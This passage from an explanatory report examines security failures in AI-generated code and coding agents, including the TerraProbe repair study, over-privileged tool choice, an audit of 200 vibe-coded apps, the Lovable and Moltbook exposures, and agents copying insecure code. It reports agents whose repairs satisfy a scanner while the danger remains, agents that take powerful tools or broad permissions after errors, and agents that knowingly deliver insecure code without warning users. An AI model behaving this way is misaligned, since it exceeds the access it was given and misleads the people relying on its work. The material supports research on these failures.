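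*TerraProbe* (Alsaid, Nebolisa and Abbas, 2026) looked for such repairs in 68 real Terraform projects from GitHub and 28 with a planted fault. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each got one attempt per project to remove one Checkov finding. Gemini removed the targeted finding in 83.3% of cases, and 10.4% of the repaired projects had no findings at all. The second figure is a poor measure of repair quality, because the models were instructed to fix one finding and leave everything else alone.

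The researchers then checked whether the danger itself was gone. They could do this only where Terraform could produce a plan, a preview of the changes it would make. Among the real projects, they could check 14 of Gemini's 68 repairs, and the danger remained in 10 of them. It also remained in 9 of 14 repairs by GPT-4o and 8 of 14 by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Gemini's repairs of planted faults removed the danger in all 23 cases that the researchers could check.

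The study's headline result, that 10 of 14 Gemini repairs (71%) were deceptive, probably overstates the problem. Many real projects couldn't produce a plan because they depended on things missing from the test environment. When the researchers supplied substitutes, they could check another 31 of Gemini's repairs, and none hid a danger. That makes 10 deceptive repairs out of 45, or about 22%.

Even the 10 cases are questionable. Nine of them involve a single Checkov rule, CKV2_AWS_11, which Alsaid and colleagues describe as a ban on policies that cover every resource. Palo Alto Networks, the company behind Checkov, documents a rule with the corresponding number, APPSEC2_AWS_11, in *AWS VPC Flow Logs not enabled misconfiguration detected in code*. That rule checks whether a network logs its traffic, which has nothing to do with permissions. If the two are the same rule, Alsaid and colleagues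 misdescribe their main example, and their count of deceptive repairs is unreliable.

In an earlier study that Alsaid and colleagues cite, Low, Cheh and Chen used GPT-4 to clear 84.7% of Checkov's alarms, but 20.4% of the apparent successes were invalid files or didn't fix the actual problem. A cleared scanner alarm is therefore decent evidence of a repair, but a team should also compare what a policy allows before and after the change.

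### Why permissions tend to grow

Suppose the clinic's agent adds a page where patients can upload forms, and the first upload fails with an "access denied" error. The careful fix is to let the app write files only to the bucket that stores the forms. The agent does this, but the next upload fails because the bucket encrypts its files and the app has no permission to use the encryption key. After the agent fixes that, a third error may appear because the app can't list the bucket's contents. The agent could have avoided these later errors by allowing every action on every resource after the first one.

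A person or agent who works until the errors stop will tend to finish with too many permissions, and nothing later prompts them to remove the extra ones. *AC4A* (2026) describes an access control system for agents. In its YOLO mode, the agent responds to a denial by adding the permission itself. The system's developers warn that this mode offers no security beyond a record of what the agent added.

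People were granting more permissions than needed to save time long before agents did. Yeboah-Duako and Datta examined 789 open-source applications built on AWS Lambda, a service that runs small pieces of code on demand. On average, an application had about 419 permissions and needed fewer than two. A minority of very broad policies raised that average, and 52% of the applications had no excess permissions. Applications with asterisks (wildcards) in their policies had far more excess permissions than those without, and developers use asterisks partly to deploy faster. Nearly one in five applications had unnecessary permissions that an attacker could use to gain more access.

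These figures don't separate human-written policies from AI-written ones, so they can't show whether agents write better or worse policies than people do. They do show that public code is often permissive, and Shaw suggests that models may write permissive configuration because so much of the public code they were trained on is like this.

No published experiment seems to have given agents a real permission error and counted how often they write a broader policy than the task needs. The AuthBench benchmark tests whether models can write the smallest sufficient set of permissions, but its prompts always include an instruction to follow least privilege, so it doesn't measure what models do when asked only to fix an error. Researchers could test this by removing one permission from a working application, asking an agent to get it running again, and comparing the new policy with the old one.

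The closest evidence is about agents that choose between ready-made tools. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, built 544 simulated tasks, each with six tools, three ordinary and three more powerful. In one task, the agent has to record an employee's new manager. It can use the normal personnel system, which checks and logs the change, or write directly to the employee database and bypass the checks. Any of the six can do the job, but each ordinary tool fails with a temporary error the first time the agent tries it.

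Six of the 11 models used a powerful tool in more than 30% of tasks before trying all the ordinary ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 did so in less than 10%. Models turned to powerful tools much more often after errors. GPT-5.2, for example, chose a powerful tool first in only 5 tasks, but switched to one in 13 tasks after one ordinary tool failed and in 35 after two failed. Infrastructure was among the worst areas for most models, with rates of 46% for DeepSeek-v3.2, 14% for GPT-5.2 and 7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

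These rates may be too low, because Yang and colleagues don't count the use of a powerful tool if the agent has already tried every ordinary one. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* that a second attempt with an ordinary tool would have worked. They repeated the test on eight models and labelled each tool with how much power it had. The labels cut the rate of premature switching by up to 19.3 percentage points, but most models still switched later. When they also told the models to follow least privilege, the most improved model finished 51% of tasks without a powerful tool, up from 19%.

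The experiments support part of the argument about permission errors, because many agents turned to more powerful tools than they needed after a failure. But the experiments don't show that agents write broader policies, since the agents already had those tools and the errors were temporary faults, such as a service under maintenance. A real permission error might make agents more likely to seek excess access, because more access does solve that problem.

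Agents also choose broader access than they need when nothing has gone wrong. *FORTIS* (2026), another benchmark of tool choice, describes models that, given a request about several items, choose a tool with access to everything instead of using an available narrow tool once for each item.

### What agents are allowed to do in practice

An agent often works with a token that its user created for something else. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent summarising the open issues in one GitHub project. The agent needs only two read-only tools, but if the user gives it an older type of GitHub token with full project access, it gets about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every project the user can reach. The token that an agent used to delete PocketOS's production database was similarly broad.

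A narrower token would be safer for the summary, but the user might next ask the agent to fix a failing build, which requires permission to change code. People who use one agent for many jobs must therefore choose between one broad token and frequent interruptions. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) reports that fine-grained permissions for agents are still uncommon. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) reviewed five commercial agents and found that the only alternative to constant permission requests was usually an AI-based safety check, which users can't always control.

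Asking users for permission each time may not restrict agents much either. One company reported that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission requests, according to Parkinson and colleagues. That figure alone doesn't show whether users approved requests without reading them or most requests were reasonable.

Software practitioners seem to weigh some of the risks. In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), they were warier of letting agents change things than of letting them read, and especially wary of deletion. But in the accompanying survey, 57% were more likely to grant a permission if they trusted the tool or its maker, though that trust has little to do with how much damage the permission allows. Practitioners also relied on backups and on Git, which keeps old versions of a project's files and so can restore deleted code but not a deleted customer database.

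Third-party add-ons can also widen what an agent does. Many agents accept "skills", packages of instructions and scripts for a particular kind of job. *SkillScope* (2026) found that skills commonly go beyond what their job requires. The excess was mostly in the plain-language instructions, so a scanner that looks only for dangerous code could miss it.

Excess permissions are common outside AI too. Parkinson and colleagues report one security vendor's finding that accounts across several cloud services used only 1% of their permissions. They add that such permissions persist because the people and programs that hold them rarely use them. This lack of use has limited the harm, since a conventional program doesn't look for another route when a request fails. An agent may well look for one, and it can then use a permission that had gone unused for years.

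## What has gone wrong in startups and apps built mostly by AI?

Researchers who closely examined a sample of live, AI-built applications found serious vulnerabilities in most of them, and several companies have left customers' data accessible to strangers. In most known cases, a researcher found and reported the flaw, so it is rarely clear whether anyone malicious had found it first. Some flaws were in the AI-generated apps themselves, but others were in the platforms used to generate and host them, and those are much weaker evidence about AI-written code.

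### An audit of 200 live applications

The most thorough evidence comes from *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, a June 2026 audit, since revised. The audit searched GitHub for traces left by coding agents and found 74,800 projects. Claude Code, for example, adds a folder named `.claude` to a project, and Lovable writes its name into the hidden description of a web page. Excluding tutorials and very small or very large projects left 38,078. Of these, the audit kept the 9,041 vibe-coded applications in which AI had made the first saved change and at least 90% of all changes and lines of code.

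The median application had 8,254 lines of code and about eight days between its first and last saved changes. About 96% were web applications, and 984 of those were live on the public internet. The team randomly picked 200 of the live ones.

Two agents, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot, each audited every application twice, with different security instructions each time. They filed 11,150 reports, which the team reduced to 2,125 by merging duplicates. Another agent then checked whether an attacker could reach each weak spot and tried to build a harmless probe of the live site, which cut the list to 1,287. Two of the researchers reviewed the rest and kept the 1,186 vulnerabilities that both judged exploitable.

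Of the 200 applications, 182 (91.0%) had at least one vulnerability, with a median of six among those affected. Of the vulnerabilities, 65.8% were rated critical or high severity. Broken access control, which includes the invoice flaw, was the largest category, with 339 cases across 64% of the applications. Injection, in which a user's text runs as a command, database query or script, affected 54%, and faulty login checks affected 51.5%.

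The audit has no comparison group of human-written apps, so it can't show that AI-built apps are worse. Four AI audits might well find a flaw in most small web applications that people wrote in eight days without a security review. The audit reports industry figures alongside its own, including a rate of 3.74% for broken access control, but warns against comparing the two directly because the methods differ so much. The sample includes only projects with public source code, some of which may be side projects with few users. Still, the sites were live and two people confirmed the flaws, which makes the findings stronger evidence than scanner warnings or benchmark scores.

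### How the flaws got in

The paper also tries to work out how each flaw arose, using the code, its comments and the history of changes. It sorts the flaws into eight failure modes in three groups. Memory defects arise when an agent loses track of a security requirement as the project grows. Objective defects arise when getting something to work takes priority over keeping it safe. Knowledge defects arise when the agent or the user doesn't recognise what security requires.

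| Group | Failure mode | Flaws | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Incomplete change propagation | 110 | The agent added a key check to new routes into the app but left 11 older routes open |
| Memory | Forgotten obligations | 50 | A note in the login code put off password checking until later, and the app went live without it |
| Objective | Demo-oriented design | 174 | The app kept login tokens in the browser in an encoding that anyone can reverse, "for demo" |
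| Objective | Function-fix side effects | 100 | To get around a login error, the agent added a second way in, with the login details written into the code |
| Knowledge | Hidden security rules | 658 | The app copied another service's response into a web page without disarming any code inside it |
| Knowledge | User-dependent security | 72 | The agent saved database backups as files, and the user uploaded them to a public GitHub project |
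| Knowledge | Hallucination | 13 | The code called an encryption function that doesn't exist, and the app carried on without encryption |
| Knowledge | Insecure instructions | 9 | The project's instructions told the agent to hide a secret key by shifting its letters along the alphabet |

More than half of the flaws fall into the category of "hidden security rules", requirements that nobody states because an experienced developer would take them for granted, such as the clinic's rule that patients see only their own bookings. This category doesn't explain much, since a beginner writing code by hand could leave out the same rule for the same reason. Most causes were also inferred from what was left in the project, so an agent that left 11 old routes open may have forgotten them or may never have opened the file they were in.

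The low count for hallucination conflicts with The Next Web's *Lovable left thousands of projects exposed for 48 days*, which says an early 2026 assessment of more than 200 vibe-coded apps found flaws traceable to hallucination in 91.5% of them. *Lovable’s 48-Day Exposure and the 6.6 Billion Dollar BOLA Vulnerability* (Wondrasek, 2026) gives the same 91.5% as the share with any exploitable vulnerability, which fits the audit far better. Functions that the AI invents usually break the program, so someone notices and fixes them before launch.

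### Which prompts and set-ups helped

The audit also tested what would have prevented these flaws. For 70 of them, it restored the project to its state before the flaw appeared, asked an agent for the same feature again, and checked whether the flaw came back. It tried eight set-ups, each three times per flaw. The baseline was GPT-5.6 Terra, OpenAI's mid-range model at the time, with a short request of the kind a non-expert might write, and each of the other set-ups changed one thing about it.

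| Change from the baseline | Runs in which the flaw came back |
|---|---|
| None | 25.7% |
| Request adds that the code should be ready for production | 11.0% |
| Agent has an add-on with security guidance | 11.9% |
| Request adds that the code should be well structured | 22.9% |
| Request tells the agent to review its changes | 23.8% |
| Stronger model (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 26.2% |
| Weaker model (GPT-5.6 Luna) | 39.5% |
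| Request includes detailed technical instructions | 45.7% |

Asking for code that was "ready for production" more than halved the rate, even though the phrase doesn't mention security. Zhao and colleagues got a smaller effect from specific security warnings in SusVibes, though the tasks and models were different. Asking for well-structured code, asking for a review, and using the stronger model each made so little difference that chance could explain it.

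Detailed technical instructions made the apps much less secure. Based on the agents' reasoning, the paper concludes that such instructions led the agents to follow the request more literally and left less room for their own judgement about security. It advises users not to supply technical details they don't fully understand. The clinic's manager might therefore get a safer app from a plain request than from a specification she had copied from elsewhere.

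The 25.7% does not estimate how many new apps are insecure, because each run counted only the flaw under test and the agent could have introduced others. Chance also affected the results. In 22% of cases, the flaw appeared in only one or two of three identical runs, so some flaws might not have returned even with the model that first produced them.

The flaws most likely to return at baseline were those that an agent had introduced while fixing an error. They returned in 13 of 27 runs at baseline, and in 7 of 27 with either of the two most effective changes. An agent that operates a live system is under the same kind of pressure, because an alarm gives it a visible error to clear but usually no information about the protection it might weaken by clearing it.

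In 90 of the 434 runs that reproduced a flaw, the agent acknowledged the risk but still delivered insecure code, often with a warning or comment instead of a fix. An engineer might act on such a comment, but a user who never opens the code won't see it.

### Row-level security and the apps built with Lovable

In a traditional web application, the browser sends requests to a program on the company's server, and that program selects what to fetch from the database. Apps built with Lovable often skip this program. The browser queries a hosted database directly, usually one from the company Supabase, so the database has to restrict which data each user can see.

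Every visitor's browser therefore receives the database's address and a key. This looks like a leak, but Supabase intends the key to be public, as the cloud security company Wiz explains in *Hacking Moltbook*. The key only identifies the project, provided that row-level security is protecting the data. In the clinic's app, row-level security would work like this:

1. A patient logs in, and her browser receives a token that contains her user ID.
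2. The browser asks the database for appointments and sends both the public key and her token.
3. The database checks whether row-level security is on for the appointments table. If it is off, the database returns every row.
4. If it is on, the database tests each row against the table's policies and returns only the rows that pass. If the table has no policies, it returns nothing.

Setting this up for reading takes two commands, adapted here from an example in Pluto Security's *CVE-2025–48757*:

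```
ALTER TABLE appointments ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;
CREATE POLICY "read_own" ON appointments FOR SELECT USING (user_id = auth.uid());
```

The first command turns row-level security on. The second lets a user read a row only if the row's `user_id` matches the ID in her token. Even with row-level security on, an agent could let every visitor read every booking by writing the condition in brackets as `true`, because every row would then pass.

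As with the invoice flaw, the app looks normal either way, because the page requests only the patient's own bookings. But an attacker can copy the public key from the page and use it to send the database a request for every booking.

Lovable's apps often lacked secure row-level rules, or had rules that didn't match what the app was supposed to allow. Palmer (2025), in *Statement on CVE-2025-48757*, dates the discovery of this problem to 20 March 2025. The Next Web reports that a check of 1,645 Lovable apps found 170, about one in ten, that let anyone reach personal information. *Lovable Vulnerability Explained*, published by Lovable's competitor Superblocks, counts 303 exposed web addresses in those 170 apps and lists emails, phone numbers and secret keys among the data. The Next Web also states that about 70% of Lovable apps had row-level security switched off entirely, but gives no source.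 The 10% and 70% figures could both be true, because an unprotected table exposes no personal information if it holds none.

The public catalogue of known vulnerabilities lists the flaw as CVE-2025-48757. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), a record kept by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives it a severity of 9.3 out of 10 and notes that Lovable disputes it. Lovable argues that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting the data in their own app. That may be true under the contract, but it leaves the job to people who chose Lovable because they can't write software, and many of them will never have heard of row-level security. Lovable later added a security scan, according to Superblocks.

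### Apps that were open to everyone

An app with no flaw in its code can also expose data if its owner publishes it without a login. In May 2026 the Israeli security company Red Access said it had found 380,000 publicly accessible apps and other items made with Lovable, Base44, Replit and Netlify. According to Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026), about 5,000 of them, or 1.3%, contained sensitive corporate data. Red Access found them while researching for its customers how employees use AI without authorisation, so it has a commercial interest in the problem looking large.

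The count is also uncertain. PPC Land, citing a WIRED report, describes more than 5,000 apps with essentially no security, of which close to 2,000 appeared to expose private data. Axios confirmed some of the cases itself, and saw a Brazilian bank's internal financial information, details of clinical trials across the UK, and a British cabinet supplier's full conversations with its customers. Red Access also described a hospital's app containing summaries of conversations between doctors and patients.

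Replit and Base44 responded that users choose whether to make their apps public. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, told Axios that public apps are meant to be accessible on the internet and that one click makes an app private. Base44 said that the owners of two of the apps had made them public on purpose, and complained that Red Access had withheld the addresses Base44 needed to investigate. Lovable said it hadn't received any addresses either. Netlify didn't respond.

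This is a fair answer for an app that somebody meant to share. But some of the apps Axios had seen went offline within days, after the companies heard about them, which suggests those owners hadn't meant to publish the data. Red Access also said some of the tools made apps public by default. And when Wiz examined Base44 in July 2025, one of its two "private" options still let anyone sign up.

### Two products with broken access rules

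Moltbook, a social network on which AI agents post and comment, attracted wide attention in January 2026. Its founder announced that he hadn't written any of its code. Researchers at Wiz browsed the site as ordinary visitors and within minutes found its Supabase key in the pages. Exposing the key would have been harmless with row-level security, but Moltbook had none, so the key gave access to the whole production database. The researcher Jameson O'Reilly found the same flaw independently.

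Anyone could have read 35,000 email addresses, 4,060 private conversations and 1.5 million tokens, each of which gave full control of an agent's account. Some conversations contained keys for OpenAI's services, so the damage could have spread beyond Moltbook. Wiz reports no misuse of the data and deleted what it had accessed.

The database also accepted changes from strangers, which Wiz proved by editing a live post. This was more serious than vandalism because agents read the site's posts, and an attacker could have planted instructions for them to follow.

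Moltbook's team, with help from Wiz, closed the hole in just under three hours. The first fix protected three tables, the second covered private messages and some other tables, and the third blocked outsiders from editing posts. Wiz then found more open tables, including one with 29,631 email addresses. Wiz traced all of this to a single configuration setting, but people who knew exactly what was wrong still needed several attempts to find everything it had left open.

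In the other case, The Next Web reports that an app's login check was reversed, so it gave full access to visitors who hadn't logged in and blocked those who had. Taimur Khan, a tech entrepreneur, examined the AI-powered education app in February 2026. Lovable hosted it and had featured it on its showcase page. The app exposed 18,697 user records, 4,538 of them from students' accounts at universities including Berkeley and Davis. Khan found 16 vulnerabilities, six of them critical, and reported them to Lovable's support desk, which closed his ticket without a reply. A person who tested the app both logged in and logged out would probably have noticed the reversed check.

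In neither case did an agent damage a running system, as agents did when they deleted databases at Replit and PocketOS.

### Flaws in the platforms themselves

A flaw in a platform that hosts thousands of apps can expose all of them at once, however well each one is written. Base44 had such a flaw in 2025. Companies used it to build internal tools, such as chatbots and personnel systems, and could restrict them to staff who logged in through the company's own account system. Wiz found that Base44's sign-up service didn't check this restriction and required only the app's ID, which appeared in the app's web address. An outsider could therefore register for a private app, confirm an email address and use the app.

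Wiz reported the flaw on 9 July 2025, and Base44's owner, Wix, fixed it within 24 hours. Wix found no sign that anyone had abused it. One repair covered every app on the platform, so customers didn't have to do anything. Fixing the row-level rules in 170 Lovable apps is harder, because each app has its own database and owner, who may have stopped paying attention to it.

Wiz doesn't say whether AI wrote the faulty sign-up service, so the case isn't evidence for or against AI-generated code. It is good evidence that vibe-coded apps depend on a few shared platforms.

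Lovable itself exposed users' chats and code for longer. Users build apps on Lovable by chatting with an agent, and anyone could look up both the chat and the code of a "public" project, much as on GitHub. Lovable later accepted that many users thought "public" meant only that others could see the finished app. Free users couldn't make projects private until May 2025. In December 2025, Lovable made projects private by default and also blocked access to the chats of public ones. In February 2026, it accidentally made those chats accessible again while reorganising permissions in its systems.

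Anyone with a free account could then read other people's chats and code. Some of the code contained database passwords and other secrets. According to Wondrasek, these included Supabase service keys, which bypass row-level security, so an app would have been open to anyone who found its key even if its row-level rules were perfect. One affected project belonged to Connected Women in AI, a Danish nonprofit, and contained the names, job titles and payment IDs of real people.

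The reporting system also failed. Wondrasek dates the faulty change to 3 February and the first report of it to 22 February. A second researcher reported the problem on 3 March. HackerOne, which screens such reports for Lovable, closed the reports without passing them on, because Lovable's outdated documents described visible chats as intended. The second researcher went public on 20 April, and Lovable deployed a fix within two hours. The exposure lasted 76 days, 48 of them after the second report.

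Lovable first denied that there had been a data breach and blamed unclear documentation. It apologised later that day but still pointed to HackerOne. Its chief executive, Osika, went further and wrote that the company's "own vulnerability disclosure process was broken".

Lovable and the researcher disagree about what the flaw was. In messages quoted by The Stack, the researcher describes requesting two projects by the same developer. The server denied access to the one from April 2026 but returned all the code of an older one. The researcher concluded that Lovable had added ownership checks for new projects and left every existing one exposed, which would closely match the audit's "incomplete change propagation". The December change could also explain the difference, since a new project would be private by default and an old one might still be public. Lovable maintains that showing the code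 of public projects was intentional. Neither side says whether AI wrote the change that reopened the chats.

### Attackers with agents

Small apps used to have some protection because few skilled attackers would spend an afternoon on something like a physiotherapy clinic's booking page. AI can now do such an inspection quickly. The agents in the 200-app audit needed 128 hours of computing time in total, less than 40 minutes per app for all four passes. They had the source code, which attackers often lack, but an attacker can easily detect a missing row-level rule without it by sending a single request to the database.

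Attackers began to use AI agents widely in autumn 2026. On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers used software that security testers had built for authorised break-ins, and ran it on cheap open models or on other models through illegally resold access. The agents tried organisations' internet-facing services in quick succession (Faisal, 2026, *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*). Some attacks took services down, and others gave the attackers a foothold inside a network.

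The NCSC stressed that none of the exploited weaknesses were new. Three weeks earlier, its chief executive, Richard Horne, had warned that attackers could now find and exploit long-tolerated vulnerabilities on a once unimaginable scale. Martin also reports that experts at that point hadn't yet seen exploitation rise in step with the number of flaws AI was uncovering.

The NCSC was describing organisations in many sectors, so the link to vibe-coded apps is an inference. It is plausible because missing access rules and exposed keys are the kind of well-known weaknesses that automated tools look for. The audit also found access control flaws in 64% of live apps. If attackers try every site they can reach, an obscure app with such a flaw is about as exposed as a famous one.

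On 1 December the NCSC published further advice after two AI models solved the hardest hacking test built by the UK's AI Security Institute. The NCSC told organisations to expose less to the internet and to install security fixes within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). A clinic with no engineer could probably install fixes that quickly only by letting an agent change the live app.

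## Do faults compound when agents build on earlier agents' work?

When coding agents copy flaws from existing code, a single mistake can spread through a project. Suppose an agent builds the clinic's appointments page without a check on who is requesting the data. If another agent later bases a test results page on it, both pages will show patients each other's records, and the next agent will have two flawed pages it could copy.

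Agents copy flaws more strongly in some settings than in others. The experiments on copying cover only one step, but simple arithmetic suggests that the share of insecure code would rise over many steps and then level off.

### The same task beside secure and insecure code

The best evidence on copying is the November 2026 study from ETH Zurich by Sun and colleagues. They gave agents the same task several times and changed only the security of the surrounding code. They measured the share of implementations that were both correct and secure, so code that didn't work counted as a failure even if it was secure.

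In the first of two settings, agents wrote the server side of small web applications, such as a service that stores and fills in text templates. The 96 tasks covered 24 applications, each in four programming frameworks. The project folder already held up to five finished but unrelated applications, which the agent didn't need to read. In one version, these applications had flaws that the new one could also have, such as letting users read files outside the intended folder. In another version, the flaws were gone, and in a third, the folder held no other applications.

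The table shows how the neighbours changed the share of correct and secure applications, in percentage points, compared with having no neighbours. The gain for Claude Opus 5 and the loss for GPT-5.6 Sol are calculated from the study's averages.

| Model | Insecure neighbours | Secure neighbours | Gap between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | −2.1 | +2.8 | 4.9 |
| GLM 5.3 | −4.5 | +1.4 | 5.9 |
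| GPT-5.6 Sol | −3.5 | +9.0 | 12.5 |
| Average | −3.4 | +4.4 | 7.8 |

The second setting used five real C and C++ projects, including the video software FFmpeg and the smart card software OpenSC. Sun and colleagues chose passages where programmers had once made a memory error, removed them, and had an agent write them again. Each project had code elsewhere that did a similar job. The researchers prepared one version of the project in which that code was safe and one in which it was unsafe, which gave 20 pairs of tasks. An implementation counted as successful if the project could be built and an input that had triggered the old error no longer crashed it.

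The effect was much larger here. Success rates were 25 to 49 percentage points lower beside insecure code, and 35.4 points lower on average. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 91% to 42%. Sun and colleagues tested Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra only in this setting, and both also lost at least 25 points.

In one OpenSC task, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol had to write code that adds a two-byte identifier to the end of a file path. It found a file for another type of card that did the same thing. In the secure version, that file first checked whether the path had room for two more bytes, and the agent copied the check along with the rest. In the insecure version, the check was missing, so the agent's code lacked it and crashed on the test input.

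The researchers suggest that the gap is larger in C and C++ because agents had to read the surrounding code to finish the job. Of 804 candidate flaws, only 253 had similar code elsewhere in the project, and the researchers reviewed about 50 of those by hand and kept 20. The 35.4-point effect was therefore measured on tasks where the agent could find a close template, and it would probably be smaller for an average programming task. The clinic's test results page may fall between the two settings, because it closely resembles the appointments page but an agent could write it without looking there.

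Flaws spread mainly to code where the same flaw could occur. When the neighbouring applications had only flaws that didn't apply to the new application, the effects were small and inconsistent.

### How instructions change the copying

In these experiments, agents copied more flaws when told to follow a project's existing structure and style, which is a common and usually sensible instruction. It raised GLM 5.3's loss beside insecure web applications from 4.5 to 9 points and widened the gaps in the C and C++ projects to between 39 and 55 points. With this instruction, the effect was also stronger with five neighbours than with one.

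Sun and colleagues also tried telling agents to be careful with existing code and not to carry over its bugs. In the web applications, this warning removed the loss for Claude Opus 5 and reduced it for GLM 5.3, but had no effect for GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents given the warning also gained less from secure neighbouring code than agents told to follow the existing style. They seem to have relied less on existing code overall, whether it was good or bad.

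A general reminder to follow security best practices also helped. With it, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded every time beside secure C and C++ code, but only 68% of the time beside insecure code. With either warning, agents' success rates in the C and C++ projects were still 11 to 32 percentage points lower beside insecure code.

### Agents often recognise the flaw when asked

Lack of security knowledge doesn't fully explain why the agents copied flaws. Sun and colleagues took flawed C and C++ implementations by three models and continued each conversation in two separate ways, asking the agent either whether its code contained any bugs or why it had written the code that way. They also checked whether the agent had told the user about the flaw unprompted.

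| Model | Found the flaw when asked to review | Said it had followed similar flawed code | Warned the user unasked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64.2% | 75.0% | 11.8% |
| GLM 5.3 | 69.7% | 75.8% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 75.8% | 78.8% | 0% |

On average, the agents recognised the flaw in their own work in 69.9% of cases and attributed their choice to existing code in 76.5%. An agent's explanation may not give the real cause, but here it is consistent with the experiment, which varied only the existing code.

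A review after each task seems worthwhile, since it takes only one more question and the agents caught 69.9% of the flaws when asked. But the researchers asked only about code they knew was flawed, so the figure doesn't show how often the agents would raise false alarms about sound code. Another AI reviewer with the same blind spots might also miss the other 30% of flaws.

### How far copying could go

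A simple model shows that a project need not become entirely insecure, even if each copied flaw can become a template for the next. The model is an illustration with an assumed starting rate, and nobody has measured a real project this way.

Suppose agents build a project in rounds, and each new piece of code follows one piece from the round before, picked at random. A new piece that follows secure code is insecure with probability *a*. If it follows insecure code, the probability is *a + g*, so *g* is the extra risk from copying. When a share *p* of the last round is insecure, the insecure share of the next round is:

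```
a × (1 − p) + (a + g) × p  =  a + g × p
```

If *a* is 0.20, *g* is 0.354 and the project starts with no flaws, the insecure share is 20% in the first round, 27.1% in the second, 29.6% in the third and 30.5% in the fourth. Each increase is about a third of the previous one, so the share levels off. At that level, *p*, each round has the same insecure share as the one before, so *p = a + g × p*. This gives *p = a / (1 − g)*, or about 31% here.

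The study's 35.4-point gap for the C and C++ projects can stand in for *g* because it is the difference between insecure and secure surroundings. The 3.4-point gap for the web applications fits less well because it is the difference between insecure neighbours and no neighbours. The matching figure for the web applications is the 7.8-point gap, which gives an insecure share of about 0.22, compared with about 0.21 using the 3.4-point gap.

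The last column of this table shows the result if the team fixes half of the insecure pieces in each round before agents build on them.

| Assumed *g* | Where it comes from | Insecure share, no repairs | Insecure share, half repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No copying | 20% | 10% |
| 0.078 | Web applications, average gap | 22% | 10% |
| 0.354 | C and C++ projects, average gap | 31% | 12% |
| 0.55 | GPT-5.6 Sol in C and C++, told to follow existing style | 44% | 14% |

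Copying can therefore raise the share of insecure code slightly or more than double it, depending on the setting. The whole project becomes insecure only if code that follows insecure code is always insecure. Repairing a flaw also prevents later code from copying it, so in the third row, fixing half of the flaws cuts the insecure share by more than half, from 31% to 12%.

Even if the insecure share of a project's code stays at 31%, the number of flaws doubles when the project doubles in size. The model may also underestimate the harm from how agents choose what to copy. They look for the most similar code, so one flawed page that many later pages resemble could do far more harm than a flawed page chosen at random. *g* may not be constant either, since more insecure neighbours had a stronger effect.

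Sun and colleagues warn that copying could steadily degrade a project's security. Their results support a rise in insecure code, but security would keep declining indefinitely only if copying became stronger as the project got worse. The study's figures count broken code as a failure. A team would usually notice such code before merging it, so the real values of *a* and *g* could differ from those in the table.

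### What happens over many rounds of editing

Repeated editing can damage code even when there is no bad example to copy. In *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025) started with ten secure programs in C and Java and had OpenAI's GPT-4o revise each one ten times in a row, with no human review. Each request was to make the code faster, add features, improve its security, or just make it better.

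The programs averaged 2.1 vulnerabilities after the first round and 6.2 in the last three rounds. The number of critical vulnerabilities rose by 37.6% after five rounds. Requests for features led to 158 vulnerabilities in total, and requests for better security led to 38. Even with the security requests, only 27% of rounds left the code more secure. In one series of vague requests to improve a database program, GPT-4o had removed a protection against malicious input by the second round.

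*SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (2026) found a similar result for GPT-4o in 96 series of revisions, with a degradation rate of 28.6% even when the prompts asked for stronger security. GPT-4o is an old model, and few teams would ask for ten unreviewed improvements in a row. These two experiments show that such decay can happen, but they give little evidence of how fast it would happen with current agents.

Newer models also let their own code decay, at least in structure. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that Snorkel AI runs. An agent writes a program and then extends it several times, starting each step (a checkpoint) with only the files from the previous one. One problem begins with a tool that searches Python code and later requires support for five more languages. An agent that built its first version entirely around Python then has to redo much of it.

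The benchmark tracks two signs of decay. Erosion, the share of a program's complexity found in already complicated functions, rose in 77% of runs. Verbosity, the share of lines that are duplicated or long-winded, rose in 75.5%. On one problem, the main function in Claude Opus 4.7's program grew from 38 to 240 lines over eight steps.

Code written by people also erodes, but more slowly. Orlanski and colleagues examined the histories of 473 Python projects and found that erosion had increased in 53% of them. Agents' code eroded about five times as fast per step. This probably overstates the difference, because each step in the benchmark can rework much of a small program, whereas one change to a large, mature project barely changes that project's average.

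Telling agents which bad habits to avoid made their initial code cleaner, but in most cases its quality then declined about as fast as it did without the instructions. The instructions also lowered GPT-5.5's strict pass rate from 14.8% to 9.2%.

The latest models have improved on one of the two measures, verbosity. At its highest effort setting, GPT-6 Astra scores 0.16 on Snorkel AI's leaderboard, compared with an average of 0.19 for the human projects, though the leaderboard may calculate verbosity slightly differently. Erosion is still higher than the human projects' 0.34, at 0.56 for GPT-6 Astra and 0.70 for Claude Opus 5.5.

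Test results matter more than erosion, because eroded code can still work. GPT-6 Astra passes 32% of checkpoints when its program only has to pass the newest step's tests, but 16% when it must also pass every test from earlier steps. So in about half of the cases where the new step works, the program fails at least one earlier test.

### Old failures do more harm than untidy code

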